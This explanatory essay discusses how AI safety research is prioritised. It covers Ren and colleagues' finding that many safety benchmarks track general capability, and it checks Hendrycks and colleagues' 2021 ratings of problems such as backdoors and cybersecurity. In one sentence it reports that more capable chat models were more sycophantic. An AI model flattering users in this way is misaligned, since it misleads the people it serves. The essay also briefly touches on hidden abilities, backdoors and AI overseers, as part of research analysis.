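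Calibration, which the 2021 scheme places under monitoring, shows how the choice of measure can decide the result. The Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, adds two quantities together:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big].$$

Here $c$ is the model's stated confidence and $p_c$ the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose model A always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while model B always states 80% and is right 90% of the time. Model A is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Model B is underconfident but gets a better score, 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Among chat models in Ren and colleagues' data, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first term alone.

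Ren and colleagues argued from these results that researchers can end up working on something that larger models would have improved anyway, whether they choose problems by reasoning backwards from a large-scale risk to a problem in machine learning or by patching the flaws of present systems. They advised researchers to report how closely a new safety benchmark tracks general ability, and to concentrate on problems that will remain or get worse as models improve. Sycophancy is one such problem, since the more capable chat models were more sycophantic.

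The study covered only 26 models, so the smaller correlations in the table could be due to chance. By the usual approximation, a correlation of −31% has a 95% interval from about −63% to 8%. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Companies that train the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, which would produce a correlation even if general ability were not responsible. Ren and colleagues partly answered this by testing models before such training, and TruthfulQA still had a 69.7% correlation with general ability.

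The criticism of scalable oversight is too broad. GPQA and QuALITY do measure knowledge and reading, so a new model's higher score on them doesn't by itself show better oversight. But an experiment on debate can use the same questions to compare a judge's verdicts with and without a debate. The judge's general ability can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both cases. Ren and colleagues replied in advance that researchers tend to abandon such careful use once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a reason to check how each study used the benchmark, but it doesn't make scalable oversight capability research in disguise.

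A danger can also be closely linked to general ability without shrinking as models improve. The negative figures for dangerous knowledge mean that more capable models knew more that could help someone build weapons. Ren and colleagues considered this almost inevitable because the benchmark tests a kind of knowledge. Still, this category, which is named for a threat, is the clearest case in the table where waiting for better models makes things worse.

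### The ratings of 2021

Another way to judge a scheme is to check its advice against later events. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues divided their four areas into 12 problems and rated each problem from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance meant how much progress on a problem would reduce the risk of catastrophe, with a three for the more plausible permanent catastrophes. A three for neglectedness meant that the leading conferences published few related papers. A three for tractability meant that a large research effort would be highly fruitful and that there were obvious places to start. Four of the problems have enough history to be worth checking.

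| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden abilities and backdoors | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial robustness | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Unintended consequences, including side effects | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The ratings for cybersecurity mostly look good in hindsight. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that there was very little research on deep learning for cybersecurity, and expected that models fine-tuned for hacking could sharply lower the skill an attacker needs. In 2025 Shah and colleagues reported that an AI model had found at least one new vulnerability in real software. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra found two unreported flaws during a test, and OpenAI placed it at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The middling rating for importance now seems too low, though Hendrycks and colleagues had called the severity of the risk speculative.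 They had also recommended clearly defensive research, but the ease of progress they foresaw has helped attackers too.

Hidden abilities deserved their top rating for importance, as governments and non-profits have since built programmes to test for them. The low rating for the tractability of side effects was also fair. A rating of one meant that the problem faced conceptual obstacles or would probably need far more advanced machine learning. Impact penalties had trouble beyond small simulated worlds, and the version for language-model agents uses other language models as overseers, which researchers could hardly have built in 2021. Lemkin's database doesn't count against the importance rating for side effects, because the scale covers only catastrophes.

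These checks are rough, because a three-point scale leaves plenty of room for generous ratings and a neglectedness rating depends on how finely one divides the subject. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that adversarial robustness was popular overall, while work on unforeseen attacks was fairly neglected. They also warned that the ratings were advice for an additional researcher, since a neglected problem would soon become crowded if everyone followed the ratings.

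Hendrycks and colleagues used both ways of sorting for cybersecurity. They began with a threat, attackers who could do more damage with less skill, and then looked for defensive work that machine-learning researchers could do, such as detecting intruders and repairing insecure code.
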